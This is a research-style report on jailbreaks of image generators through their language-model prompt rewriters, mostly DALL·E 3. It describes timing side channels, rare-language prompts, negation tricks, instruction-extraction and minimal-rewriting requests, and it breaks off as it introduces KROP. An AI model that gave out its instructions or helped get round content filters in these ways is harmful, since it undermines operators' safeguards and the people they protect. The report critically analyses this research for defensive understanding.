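# Jailbreak attacks that exploit the language-model rewriting stage of image generators

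## How hosted image generators rewrite a user's prompt

Hosted image generators, such as the image feature in ChatGPT, draw pictures from written descriptions. People use them through a website, a chat window or a programming interface (API), and have no access to the model itself. In many of these services, a language model (the rewriter) rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, which draws the picture. The image model receives only the rewritten text (the revised prompt), which is usually much longer than the original.

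The companies that run these services forbid some images, such as sexual images and graphic violence. A jailbreak is a request designed to obtain a forbidden image anyway. The rewriter can block a jailbreak by removing harmful content from the request before the image model receives it, but it can also help one succeed. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers showed that attackers can exploit a language model's ability to follow instructions, its wide knowledge, and its tendency to combine scattered details into one coherent scene.

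### One request on its way through the pipeline

In simplified form, a request passes through these stages:

user's text → rewriter → input filter → text encoder → image model → output filter

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 (2023) on the Azure cloud, gives a harmless example. The user types a six-word prompt, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", and the rewriter expands it to 86 words. It adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier, all drawn from what the language model had learned about Seattle.

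The input filter then checks the text before any drawing starts. Some filters only look for banned words, while more elaborate ones convert the text into a list of numbers and measure how close it lies to known harmful content. The skyline prompt passes either kind. The text encoder then turns the revised prompt into numbers that the image model can use. In most current designs, the image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, until it has produced a picture. Finally, the output filter examines the picture, in some services together with the text that led to it. If the picture passes, the user receives the watercolor and, on Azure, the revised prompt in a field beside it.

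Services differ in where they put the checks. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) identifies four possible places to check, which are the user's original text, the rewriter's output, the encoder's numerical output and the finished picture. Microsoft lists filtering as the step after rewriting. A filter placed before the rewriter examines only what the user typed, so it misses anything the rewriter adds. One placed after the rewriter can catch those additions, but if it receives only the revised prompt, it can't check the user's own wording, which may have been the clearest evidence of what the user wanted.

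### Why developers added a rewriter, and how it became a safety layer

Developers added the rewriting stage to get better pictures. Image models draw better when the prompt specifies details such as the light, viewpoint and weather, which a six-word prompt about Seattle leaves open. Villa and colleagues report that the language model in DALL·E 3 had instructions to make the user's prompt more descriptive for this reason. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, tells users that prompts of 30 to 80 words usually work best. The smaller service Venice gives a similar reason in *Prompt Enhancement*, saying that image models follow richer descriptions more reliably.

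When the rewriter adds detail, it also interprets the request. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", where the scarf could belong to either animal. The revised prompt gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. These choices are harmless here, but the image model follows them as though the user had asked for them.

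The language model that rewrites a user's prompt is also a natural place to apply safety rules, and DALL·E 3 set the precedent for using it both ways. The simplest protection is refusal. Language models in commercial services are trained to decline some requests, and Villa and colleagues describe how a service can detect a refusal and return an error to the user. They also note that this protection is unreliable because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and accepted on the next.

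The rewriter can also change a request and let it continue. Microsoft gave its DALL·E 3 rewriter default guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, trademarked characters and several categories of harmful content. Under such guidance, a request for a named tennis champion eating soup might reach the image model as a request for "a tennis player" eating soup. Similarly, softening replaces harsh or explicit words with milder ones. Villa and colleagues found softening in DALL·E 3 and treat it as an implicit filter because it protects the service without visibly blocking the request.

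A refusal ends the request, but a softened request still goes to the image model, so its safety depends on how thoroughly the rewriter softened it. The rewriter is also instructed to make the same text fuller and more vivid. These two instructions can conflict within a single sentence when a request is near the limit of what the service allows, though they don't for an ordinary subject such as a skyline.

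### Which services rewrite prompts now

DALL·E 3 is no longer available to developers. Microsoft retired it on Azure on 4 March 2026. OpenAI announced the end of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in its API in its *Deprecation Reminder*, and Notebookcheck reports that it removed both on 12 May 2026. Measurements on DALL·E 3 therefore describe a retired product, though the prompt-rewriting setup it introduced is still in use.

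OpenAI is the clearest current case. In its Responses API, a general-purpose language model handles the conversation and calls an image model as a tool. OpenAI states that the language model automatically revises the prompt and that the developer can read the revised version in the reply. OpenAI's *Image generation* also describes an Image API, in which the developer names the image model directly and doesn't select a conversational model. The revision OpenAI documents applies to the Responses API, so an attack result for "OpenAI's image generator" is hard to interpret without knowing which API the researchers used. The image models also change quickly, and by November 2026 OpenAI was recommending version 2.6 of its GPT Image line as the replacement for several earlier versions.

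Google offered the most explicit rewriter. According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model added detail to prompts for its Imagen models by default, and developers who turned it off risked poorer images that matched their prompts less well. Google lists one Imagen 3 version and three Imagen 4 versions with that default. But Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* deprecated the entire Imagen family, with shutdown as early as 17 August 2026, and directed developers to Gemini image models. Those models use a different design, in which one multimodal system both interprets the request and draws the image.

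Other services often make rewriting optional. Black Forest Labs offers a "prompt upsampling" option for FLUX.2 that automatically adds detail to prompts, and Venice lets developers turn on a similar enhancement for new pictures and edits. The evidence for xAI's Grok Imagine is thinner. *Grok Imagine Image*, from the hosting company fal, documents a field for the enhanced prompt behind each picture, but xAI's own *Image & Video Overview*, updated on 17 November 2026, doesn't mention rewriting. Grok Imagine probably rewrites prompts, at least when used through fal, but a field in another company's interface is weak evidence of how it does so.

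### What an attacker can see and do

The attacker in this literature is usually a malicious user with only ordinary access to the generator. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. The attacker can choose the input and see the output, but cannot inspect the model's architecture or parameters. The output is an image or a refusal, sometimes with the revised prompt.

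If a user asks for an umbrella and gets a raincoat, the revised prompt shows whether the rewriter removed the umbrella or the image model drew badly. The user can't tell this from the picture alone. Villa and colleagues suppose that OpenAI returned the revised prompt to help honest users improve their requests, but it helps attackers in the same way. Villa and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker the revised prompt and unlimited requests. *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker receives only a picture or a notice that the service has refused the request.

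Actual services fall between these assumptions. Google returned the rewritten text only when the original had fewer than 30 words. Black Forest Labs reports whether its moderation stopped the input or the finished output, and names the category, such as violence. These details help developers explain failures to customers, but they also show attackers which filter to work on next.

The assumption of unlimited requests favors the attacker. OpenAI asks applications that serve individual users to send a stable identifier for each one, which lets the company link repeated attempts by the same person. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that security systems easily detect and block frequent queries. An attack that needs hundreds of tries may therefore work poorly from a single account, even if it works well in a laboratory.

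### Whose language model does the work

Papers on "jailbreaking image models with language models" cover two different situations. In one of them the attacker owns the language model and uses it as a writing aid. Two examples from 2025 will do:

- Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, present PromptTune, which trains the attacker's language model to reword blocked requests so that they pass the filters and still produce the intended picture.
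- Reason2Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a language model on 400 worked examples of such rewording, and then by trial and error, with rewards for prompts that pass the filters and yield matching pictures.

The attacker's model writes the text, and the service is only the target. Jiang and colleagues tested on SDXL-Turbo, an image model, with no rewriter in the path. They added three filters to it and, separately, two methods that alter the image model itself. Liu and colleagues list at least five more text-to-image attacks in which a language model composes or substitutes the wording.

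This report concerns attacks in which the service's own rewriter does part of the attacker's work. The attacker, who may have no language model, submits a request that looks acceptable, and the rewriter, in its normal operation, turns it into a prompt that the attacker could not have submitted directly. The service supplies both the computation and the knowledge the attacker lacks.

Researchers can test whether an attack depends on the rewriter by sending the same prompt to the same image model with the rewriter switched off. If the attack works just as well, the rewriter was not the weakness. Imagen and FLUX.2 allowed users to switch it off, but Microsoft did not let Azure customers do so for DALL·E 3, the target of many of these attacks. Researchers therefore had to infer the rewriter's contribution from revised prompts and from differences between systems.

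The two situations can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues sent the output of their own language model to DALL·E 3, where a second rewriter processed it before it reached the image model. Their success rate for DALL·E 3 does not show whether that rewriter hindered the attack, helped it or made no difference.

### How researchers count success

Two easily confused rates appear throughout the literature. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that pass the filters, whatever the picture shows. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass the filters and yield a picture that a human or automatic judge finds to contain the forbidden content.

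Suppose a service forbids pictures of umbrellas, and two attackers make 100 attempts each. The numbers are invented.

| | Pictures returned | Pictures with an umbrella | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with vague wording | 90 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| Attacker with more direct wording | 40 | 30 | 40% | 30% |

The vague attacker's bypass rate is more than twice the direct attacker's, but its attack success rate is less than a third as high. A rewriter widens the gap between bypass rate and attack success rate. If it changes "umbrella" to "raincoat", the filters find nothing to stop, the user receives a picture of someone in a raincoat, and the attempt counts as a bypass even though the protection worked. A high bypass rate alone is therefore nearly uninformative for a service whose rewriter softens prompts.

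Jiang and colleagues measure filters by their bypass rate, the share of prompts that get past them. In one test set, the version of PromptTune without any special training got 90% of its prompts past a keyword filter but only 24% past a filter that compares meanings. These figures are a fair measure of the filters, but the 90% is not the share of harmful pictures, because they score the content of the pictures separately.

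The attack success rate depends on how many chances the attacker gets and has to be compared with the rate for undisguised requests. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, a request counted as a success if any of up to six prompts worked, with four pictures for each prompt and a vision-language model as judge. Against the older model Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gave a success rate of 90%, compared with about 60% for a single prompt. They then sent prompts developed on Stable Diffusion to two commercial services. On DALL·E 3, the success rate was 68%, compared with 9% for the original, undisguised requests. On Midjourney it was 64%, but the undisguised requests already succeeded about half the time. The attack therefore raised the success rate by 59 percentage points on DALL·E 3 and by about 14 on Midjourney.

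Studies can also measure success for single use or re-use of a prompt. Single-use success means that an attacker obtained the picture at least once during the search, while the re-use rate is how often the same prompt works when someone sends it again. If a prompt succeeds one time in five and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends it six times gets at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, but its re-use rate is still 20%. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the larger one makes the prompt look far more dependable than it is.

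Rewriters add to this uncertainty because their output varies. In an example from Google, the rewriter turns a request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes into two texts, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket. When an attacker repeats a prompt, the image model may therefore be working from new words as well as new random noise.

Many papers also report CLIP similarity, a score of how well a picture and a text match. CLIP is a model that converts both pictures and texts into vectors, that is, lists of numbers, in a shared space. If u is the vector of the picture and v the vector of the text, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

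similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A higher score means a closer match. In practice, the scores fall within a narrow range. When Jiang and colleagues tested image models that developers had altered to avoid harmful content, every average score, for every attack and for the unmodified prompts, was between 0.186 and 0.260. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for a match at 0.26. Because the scores are so close together, a small change in the threshold can change whether many images count as matches. The score also covers the scene as a whole, so an image of a rainy street full of people in raincoats may match "a rainy street with an umbrella" rather well even if it contains no umbrella.

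If a service rewrites prompts, the choice of text to put into the formula also matters, because a softened picture may match the revised prompt closely but the user's original request poorly. Only a comparison with the original request gives evidence of whether the attacker got what they wanted.

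## DALL·E 3: what its rewriter softened and what it let through

OpenAI published little about the checks inside DALL·E 3, so in 2024 Villa and colleagues tried to infer them from the system's responses. They collected 42 prompts that earlier researchers had used to attack image generators, prepared them in 27 languages, and sent each one in three versions. One version was the bare prompt. The other two asked the rewriter to add no detail, and differed in whether they asked it to translate the text into English. DALL·E 3 returned a picture for 1,750 of the 3,402 requests, a bypass rate of 51%. For comparison, they also tested DALL·E 2, which had no rewriter.

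Nobody can repeat these experiments on OpenAI's services today. ChatGPT kept a dedicated DALL·E version for a few months after the API removal, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* gave its retirement date as 30 August 2026. On Azure, a Microsoft moderator said in *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)* (2026) that existing deployments could qualify for six more months, but that extension would have ended by early September.

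Bing Image Creator is the one doubtful case. It still offered DALL·E 3 in November 2025, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). Microsoft has since made its own model the default, and it is unclear from Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026) whether users can still choose DALL·E 3. Villa and colleagues published their data, with codes in place of the harmful prompts, so other researchers can at least reanalyze the old results.

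### How response times revealed the order of the filters

Much of the evidence comes from a side channel, which is information in a system's behavior (here its speed) rather than its answers. Looking up a word in a list takes almost no time, while generating an image takes many seconds, so the delay before a refusal shows roughly how far the request got.

Villa and colleagues first tried the idea on DALL·E 2. They took 25 words that the service rejected, including the names of political leaders, and misspelled each one. The service always rejected the correctly spelled words within a quarter of a second. It also rejected the misspelled ones, but always took longer. The simplest explanation is that the service first checked prompts against a list of banned words, then ran a slower filter that still recognized the misspelled words. This second filter may have compared the numerical form of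 the prompt with known harmful content.

DALL·E 3's fastest refusal in about 4,000 requests took 1.07 seconds, compared with under 0.14 seconds on DALL·E 2. Either the rewriter ran before any filter, or DALL·E 3 had a much slower first filter. Villa and colleagues favor the first explanation because identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The rewriter words the prompt differently on each attempt, so a filter applied after it could give different results, while a fixed filter on the user's own text would not. The rewriter's own refusals also vary, which would produce the same pattern.

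Most refusals on DALL·E 3 arrived within five seconds. A smaller group took about 12.5 seconds, slightly longer than the most common time for a successful image. This delay suggests that the service generated an image and then withheld it.

ChatGPT could be studied more closely because it leaked the rewriter's output. While the rewriter was working, OpenAI's server sent the revised prompt to the user's browser piece by piece, then signalled that it was complete. The page never displayed this text, but Villa and colleagues recorded their own browser's traffic to time rewriting and drawing separately for 362 requests. The requests were based on harmless photo captions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the rewriter. A threshold of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages best, with nearly all times below it belonging to rewriting and nearly all times above it to drawing.

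They report an F1 score of 0.99 for this split. F1 combines precision P (the share of times labeled "rewriting" that really were rewriting) with recall R (the share of rewriting times that got the label):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Only five rewriting times fell on the wrong side of the threshold, and no other times did. With one rewriting time per request, precision is 1, recall is 357/362 (about 0.986), and F1 is 0.993.

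The score describes how well the threshold sorts harmless requests into two stages. To locate the filters, Villa and colleagues provoked 40 errors in ChatGPT and compared their timing with the 4.8-second threshold. Errors that mentioned the content policy or sending requests too quickly came before the threshold, while errors that mentioned an unspecified problem with drawing all came after it. Villa and colleagues suspect that an output filter caused these late errors. However, technical faults during drawing would also produce late errors, and 40 errors is a small sample. The late refusals in the API are better evidence because they come from more than 3,000 requests.

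Villa and colleagues inferred that the system runs a rewriter that can refuse, a filter on the revised prompt, a filter on the encoder's output, the image model, and finally a filter on the picture. The timing supports at least one check before the image is drawn and probably one after, but it doesn't distinguish between the two filters that come between the rewriter and the image model. To infer how each filter probably works, they also relied on earlier research and OpenAI's brief descriptions of its safety measures.

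The delay helps an attacker even when every refusal carries the same message. A refusal after two seconds means the system rejected the wording, while one after 13 seconds means it accepted the wording but rejected the picture. The threshold depends on how fast each component runs, so it would have to be measured again for any other rewriter or interface. Villa and colleagues reported the ChatGPT leak to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

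### How much milder the revised prompts were

The order of the stages matters because the filter on the text saw what the rewriter had written, and the rewriter usually made harsh requests milder. To measure this softening, Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate tool that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector, o for the original prompt and r for the revised one, and compared the lengths of the two vectors:

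change in toxicity = (|r| − |o|) / |o| × 100%

They also calculated the cosine of the angle between o and r to check whether the revised prompt had the same mix of harms. Suppose there were only two categories, and a prompt's scores fell from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.06 and 0.08. The length would drop from 1 to 0.1, a change of −90%, but the angle would be zero, because the revised prompt has the same mix of harms at a tenth of the strength.

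DALL·E 3 accepted 33 prompts from the English set, and their toxicity fell by a mean of 64.46% and a median of 83.72%. The gap suggests that the softening was uneven, and it is compatible with the rewriter occasionally making a prompt more toxic. A score can fall by at most 100% but rise by any amount, so a few large increases would shrink the mean reduction while barely changing the median. In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, if nine scores fell by 84% and one rose by 110%, the median reduction would be 84% and the mean about 65%.

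The 33 prompts are also a selected group, because they exclude the requests that DALL·E 3 refused. If a filter checks the revised prompt, it is more likely to reject requests that the rewriter softened badly, so the rewriter may have softened the refused requests less. On the other hand, two of the three versions asked the rewriter to add no detail, which may have limited its softening. It is also unclear whether the 33 come from 42 prompts, an acceptance rate of 79%, or from all 126 English requests, a rate of 26%.

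The most important limit is that the Moderation API scored text. In the one example the paper prints, the rewriter turned a blunt request for a photograph of a suffering child into a longer, gentler description, and the toxicity score fell by 97.81%. The revised prompt still described a malnourished child with visible injuries, and mainly added a sad expression and a note that the picture should inspire empathy. The rewriter removed harsh language here but kept most of the visible content, so an image model could draw much the same scene from either text. The drop in the score is therefore a poor measure of how much milder the picture was.

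The measurements are still good evidence that softening offered some protection, because a typical accepted English prompt lost most of its measured toxicity before reaching the image model. Villa and colleagues did not generate images from the same prompts with and without rewriting, so it is unknown how much less toxic the rewriting made the images.

### What DALL·E 2 refused and DALL·E 3 accepted

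Villa and colleagues sent the same 84 prompts to DALL·E 3 and to the older DALL·E 2, which had no rewriter.

| | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepted | 47 | 11 |
| DALL·E 2 refused | 8 | 18 |

DALL·E 2 accepted 58 prompts and DALL·E 3 accepted 55, so neither was clearly stricter. They disagreed on 19 prompts. Villa and colleagues were mainly interested in the eight that only DALL·E 3 accepted. If OpenAI had simply put the old filter at the front of the new system, DALL·E 3 would have refused those eight too.

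The table isn't enough to tell whether the rewriter made DALL·E 3 safer, because the two systems also differed in their filters and image models. All 84 prompts were in languages with little text online, so the result may not hold for English. The table also counts accepted prompts, and acceptance isn't equivalent in the two systems. DALL·E 3's rewriter could translate an unfamiliar language into English before the image was generated, whereas DALL·E 2 generated images from the original words and may have produced something unrelated. Some of the 19 disagreements may also be due to chance, because DALL·E 3 could refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time.

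Villa and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had kept the old filter but moved it behind the rewriter, where it would check only softened text. From the revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had already turned into pictures, they took the 100 with the highest toxicity scores and gave them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23. DALL·E 3 had let all 100 through, so it can't have been using the same filter after the rewriter.

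Those 23 prompts are the clearest sign in the study that softening could fall short, because the older DALL·E 2's filters refused them even after DALL·E 3's rewriter had revised them and its later filters had accepted the result. The 23% isn't a general failure rate, since the researchers deliberately picked the worst revised prompts they had. A refusal by DALL·E 2 also doesn't prove that the text was harmful, because its word list could block innocent uses of a banned word.

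They used the same reasoning to ask whether the Moderation API was itself one of DALL·E 3's filters. The API flagged 363 of the 3,402 original prompts, and DALL·E 3 drew pictures for 19 of those. It also flagged 11 revised prompts that had produced pictures. A flag from the API evidently didn't block a request, although DALL·E 3 refused 95% of the flagged prompts, compared with 43% of the rest. DALL·E 3's own checks therefore caught many prompts that the API missed, at least in a collection where most prompts were not in English.

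### Requests in languages with little training text

Language models learn to avoid harmful output partly from human feedback, and companies usually gather most of that feedback in English. What the models learn carries over poorly to languages that are rare in their training data. Other researchers had already used this weakness to attack chatbots. Villa and colleagues tested whether it also made DALL·E 3's rewriter soften prompts less.

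They ranked languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers often use for training. English accounts for 45.5% of its pages and Yiddish for 0.0017%. DALL·E 3 accepted prompts more often in several of the rarest languages than in English. But acceptance varied much more among rare languages than among common ones, and some rare languages gave an attacker no advantage.

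Acceptance rates measure only bypass, so Villa and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to identify harmful pictures. Yiddish prompts produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English ones, and Maori prompts more than 1.4 times as many. Each language had the same 126 requests, so these figures are close to ratios of attack success rates.

The counts behind the ratios are small. The paper's chart of harmful pictures ends at 20 per language. If Yiddish had at most 20, English had at most eight, and Maori led English by only about four pictures, a lead that a few different classifier decisions could erase. The researchers also singled out Yiddish and Maori from 26 alternatives to English, and in a group that size some languages will score high by luck. The Yiddish result is stronger than the Maori one, but the general finding that protection was uneven is more reliable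 than either ratio.

Suppose a rewriter has learned, mostly from English examples, to replace umbrellas with raincoats. A user asks in Yiddish for a woman with an umbrella. The rewriter knows enough Yiddish to translate the sentence, but it replaces umbrellas less reliably in that language, so the English revised prompt still contains the umbrella and the image model draws it. Without a rewriter, the image model might have understood little of the Yiddish. An attacker could benefit in the same way from a rewriter that can translate a language but whose safety training is weaker in it.

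Translation into English should also have helped the defense, because the filter behind the rewriter could then check English text whatever language the user chose. In that case, the extra harmful pictures would have come from weaker softening or fewer refusals by the rewriter, not from the filter failing on Yiddish text. The experiment can't confirm this, because one of the three versions included an instruction to leave the prompt in its original language, and the published results combine all three. In that version, the filter and the image model may both have handled the untranslated text badly.

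### A room with no elephant

The other weakness comes from a difference in how the rewriter and the image model process the same sentence. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 with such a difference in mind. Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's paper on the system, that they trained its image model mostly on long, machine-written captions. Image models do poorly with prompts unlike their training text, so the researchers had GPT-4 expand short prompts into the same style. They also found that GPT-4 could spell out complicated relationships that would be hard for a relatively small image model to learn.

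On DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, DALL·E 3 drew 70.4% of the original prompts correctly and 81.0% after GPT-4 lengthened them, as judged by a version of GPT-4 that can examine pictures. In one prompt, a description of a small boat, nearly every word was misspelled. GPT-4 rewrote it in clear English and added a lake and birds in the background. The rewriter can therefore clarify text that the image model would misinterpret, but the image model still has to draw from whatever the rewriter writes.

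Suppose a service forbids pictures of elephants, and its rewriter is instructed never to ask for one. A user requests a living room with no elephant in it. The rewriter treats this as a request for an ordinary living room, so it doesn't apply the rule against elephants. It adds details about the sofa, the carpet and the afternoon light, and keeps the statement that there is no elephant. The image model responds strongly to "living room" and "elephant" but hardly at all to "no", so it draws an elephant on the carpet.

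Villa and colleagues describe the same effect with DALL·E 3's rules against public figures and copyrighted characters. They learned these rules by getting the rewriter to reveal its instructions. The rewriter replaced a politician's name with a general description when a prompt asked for that politician directly. A prompt for someone who was *not* that politician didn't break the rule, but the image model, they report, then ignored the "not".

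For this to work, the rewriter has to keep the excluded thing in its text, the image model has to draw it anyway, and the output filter has to miss it. A good description of a room without an elephant wouldn't mention elephants, so a rewriter that left the word out would defeat the attack. Villa and colleagues don't report how often any of these conditions were met.

Villa and colleagues offer two pictures that contradict their prompts. One prompt asked for a politician without a face mask, and the other for a magazine cover that differed from a famous magazine's. The rule was meant to stop prompts that named a public figure, but neither of these did. The pictures show that DALL·E 3 could ignore an exclusion, but not how reliably an attacker could use this to get a forbidden picture. The team also released tests so that others could check their main results. These tests cover timing, softening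 and rare languages, but not negation.

They support the claim with one measurement. Using an open version of CLIP, they converted two sentences into vectors, one asking for a particular politician and the other for someone who was not that politician. The cosine similarity was 95.64%, an angle of about 17 degrees. The sentences differ by only one short word, though, and would probably score high for that reason alone. A useful comparison would be the same sentence with a different politician's name. If that also scored 95%, the measurement would show only that similar sentences have similar vectors.

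### Which text encoder DALL·E 3 used

A more basic problem with this measurement is that DALL·E 3 probably didn't use CLIP to encode its prompts. Villa and colleagues assume that it did, and trace the failure to CLIP's training, which covers what a picture contains but not what is missing from it. But Betker and colleagues suspect that "the T5 text encoder we used" is why DALL·E 3 often misspells words inside pictures. T5 is a language model that Google trained on text alone. In their appendix, Betker and colleagues name T5 XXL, a large version, as the encoder in their experimental models, and they describe DALL·E 3 as a scaled-up version of those models.

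The published evidence suggests that T5, not CLIP, passed the word "elephant" to the image model. In the paper, CLIP has other roles. It supplied a compressed form of each picture to the model that wrote the training captions, and it scored how well finished pictures matched their prompts. OpenAI could also have used CLIP in one of DALL·E 3's filters. Betker and colleagues leave out many details of the final product, and OpenAI could have changed the encoder before the tests in 2024.

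The 95.64% figure therefore comes from a different encoder than the one DALL·E 3 most likely used. It also compares only one summary vector per sentence, whereas the image model in the design Betker and colleagues describe uses the encoder's full output. It does this through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets it weight parts of the text differently as it generates the image. Even a very high similarity between two summary vectors would therefore not prove that the word "no" had disappeared.

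The observed failure could still be real but have a different cause. According to Betker and colleagues, 95% of the captions used to train DALL·E 3 came from a model that described the main subject, surroundings, background, colors and style. Such captions describe what is in a picture and would seldom mention what isn't. The word "elephant" would almost always appear with a picture of an elephant, so the image model would have few chances to learn what "no elephant" should look like. It could therefore fail to use the negation even if the encoder represented it correctly.

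This explanation is an inference, but DALL·E 3 had a similar weakness with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". Betker and colleagues attribute that weakness to the captioning model, which was unreliable at stating where objects were. The problem with negation may also have come from the captions, in which case replacing the encoder would not have fixed it.

Researchers could have tested the claim by requesting 100 images of a room with an elephant, 100 of a room with no elephant, and 100 of a room without mentioning elephants, then counting the elephants in each group. They would also have needed to read the revised prompts to tell whether the rewriter had dropped the word or the image model had ignored the "no". This would have been easy while the service was running, because DALL·E 3 returned its revised prompts to developers.

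## Requests that use the rewriter's obedience and knowledge

The negation trick against DALL·E 3 depended on knowing the rewriter's rules, and Villa and colleagues learned those rules by asking the rewriter for them. They attribute its compliance with such requests to a basic weakness of language models, the failure to separate instructions from data.

A language model reads its input as one sequence of words and word fragments. For a rewriter, the sequence begins with the developer's instructions, such as a rule to translate everything into English, and continues with the user's request. Special markers usually separate the two, and developers train the model to prioritize their instructions. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the user's request can still work as an instruction. The boundary is firmer in databases, where a programmer can send the command and the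 user's data separately, and the database then never runs the data as a command.

OpenAI controlled much of DALL·E 3 through text of this kind. In one example from Villa and colleagues, a ChatGPT user asks for a fluffy cat. The language model writes a revised prompt, OpenAI's software passes it to DALL·E 3, and a hidden message then tells the language model not to describe the picture again. When a filter blocked a request, a similar message told the model to explain the refusal and not to retry until the user made a new request. These messages were English sentences in the same stream as the user's words.

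A rewriter has to follow some instructions in the user's text, because its job is to carry out the user's wishes. Users can reasonably ask for changes to the picture, such as "make the sky green", or to the rewriting, such as "don't add any detail". Because the rewriter follows such instructions, an attacker can ask it to rewrite less, ask it for the developer's rules, or get it to add something that the attacker never wrote.

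### Asking for less rewriting

Ordinary users had good reasons to want less rewriting. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter changed this to an emblem of openness and artificial intelligence, and the user got a green coin with a dollar sign.

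An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL·E 3 suggested workarounds, including telling the rewriter that the user was testing very simple prompts and wanted no detail added. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* recommended the same wording to Azure customers, saying it ensured minimal rewriting. Those customers could not turn the rewriter off, so this instruction was the closest alternative.

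The wording may matter, but the evidence is one user's experience. In the same forum thread, a user reported that this first workaround kept the rewriter from changing the prompt. When the user tried a second one, which said that the prompt already had full detail, the rewriter still expanded a short request for a painting of a sunflower with bees into several sentences about the petals, the sky and the bees' stripes. Perhaps the second wording failed because it was obviously untrue of such a short prompt, but one trial isn't enough to tell.

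Villa and colleagues based the two instructions they added in their tests on the official wording. They pooled the results, so it is unknown whether either instruction changed the acceptance rate, the softening or the number of harmful pictures.

The one revised prompt they print in their discussion of softening suggests that the rewriter followed these instructions only in part. It opens with "Incredibly simple image", probably because the added instruction had described the prompts as extremely simple. The rewriter apparently took a remark about the prompt as a description of the picture. It still added detail, expanding 13 words to 54.

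Asking for minimal rewriting may let an attacker's harsh wording reach the image model unsoftened. But Microsoft ran its content filter after the rewriter, so the filter would receive the harsher wording too. The request therefore helps only when the filter is less effective than the rewriter against the content in question. Villa and colleagues don't measure this trade-off. They do note that short revised prompts also make it easier to infer from response times which filter refused a request, because the time taken to write them is more predictable.

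### Asking for the developer's instructions

Villa and colleagues obtained two sets of instructions on 29 July 2024, one from ChatGPT and one from the DALL·E 3 API. ChatGPT's language model could answer in the conversation. The API returned only a picture and its revised prompt, so they asked the rewriter to put its instructions into the revised prompt. They considered ChatGPT more exposed because it accepted longer inputs and explained its refusals, while the API returned generic error messages.

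The two sets overlapped but differed in how they handled forbidden subjects:

| Subject | ChatGPT | API |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | If the user gives a name, draw someone of similar gender and build who doesn't look like that person | Don't draw them, and don't include names or hints |
| Artists with work after 1912 | Replace the name with adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the main medium | Don't imitate their style |
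| Copyrighted characters | Don't name or describe them, and describe a specific different character instead | Don't name or describe them |
| Descent and gender of people | No rule | Vary both, with equal probability for each descent |

Villa and colleagues call the differences small and mention mainly the rule on diversity, but the other rows matter more for security. ChatGPT's rules told the rewriter what to write instead of the forbidden subject, so many requests would continue in altered form. The API's rules mostly prohibited things without giving a replacement. However, the API text may have been incomplete, so some of these differences may come from the extraction rather than OpenAI's design.

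The language model could also have invented the extracted text, since a model asked for hidden instructions can produce a plausible set that no developer wrote. The API's answers varied, so Villa and colleagues asked several times and compared the results. They also suggest breaking a rule to see whether the rewriter reacts as the rule predicts, but don't report doing this systematically. Their work on negation provides some evidence of this kind, because the rewriter left out a politician's name, as both sets of rules would predict.

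The news site The Decoder reported that DALL·E 3 gave the same text to different accounts. The site took this as a sign that the text was genuine, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. A model is unlikely to make up the same long text every time. The repetition is weaker evidence that the text is complete, because a model could leave out the same rule each time. The main rules are probably real, since Microsoft publicly described similar guidance for its own DALL·E 3 service.

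Knowing the rules shows an attacker which wording to avoid, but doesn't by itself produce a forbidden picture. OpenAI's Responses API still returns the revised prompt, so an attacker could try the same method there, though newer models may be less likely to reveal their instructions.

### Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting

An attacker can also leave the forbidden words out of the request and rely on the rewriter to supply them. Martin and Yeung (2024), of the security company HiddenLayer, named this approach in *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*. They modeled it on return-oriented programming, an established way of attacking ordinary software.

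Many computer systems refuse to run code that an attacker has inserted into memory. Return-oriented programming gets around this by using short sequences of instructions, called gadgets, from legitimate software already on the machine. Each gadget ends with a "return" instruction, which makes the processor jump to an address stored in memory. An attacker who controls those addresses can run the gadgets in an order that does what the attacker wants.

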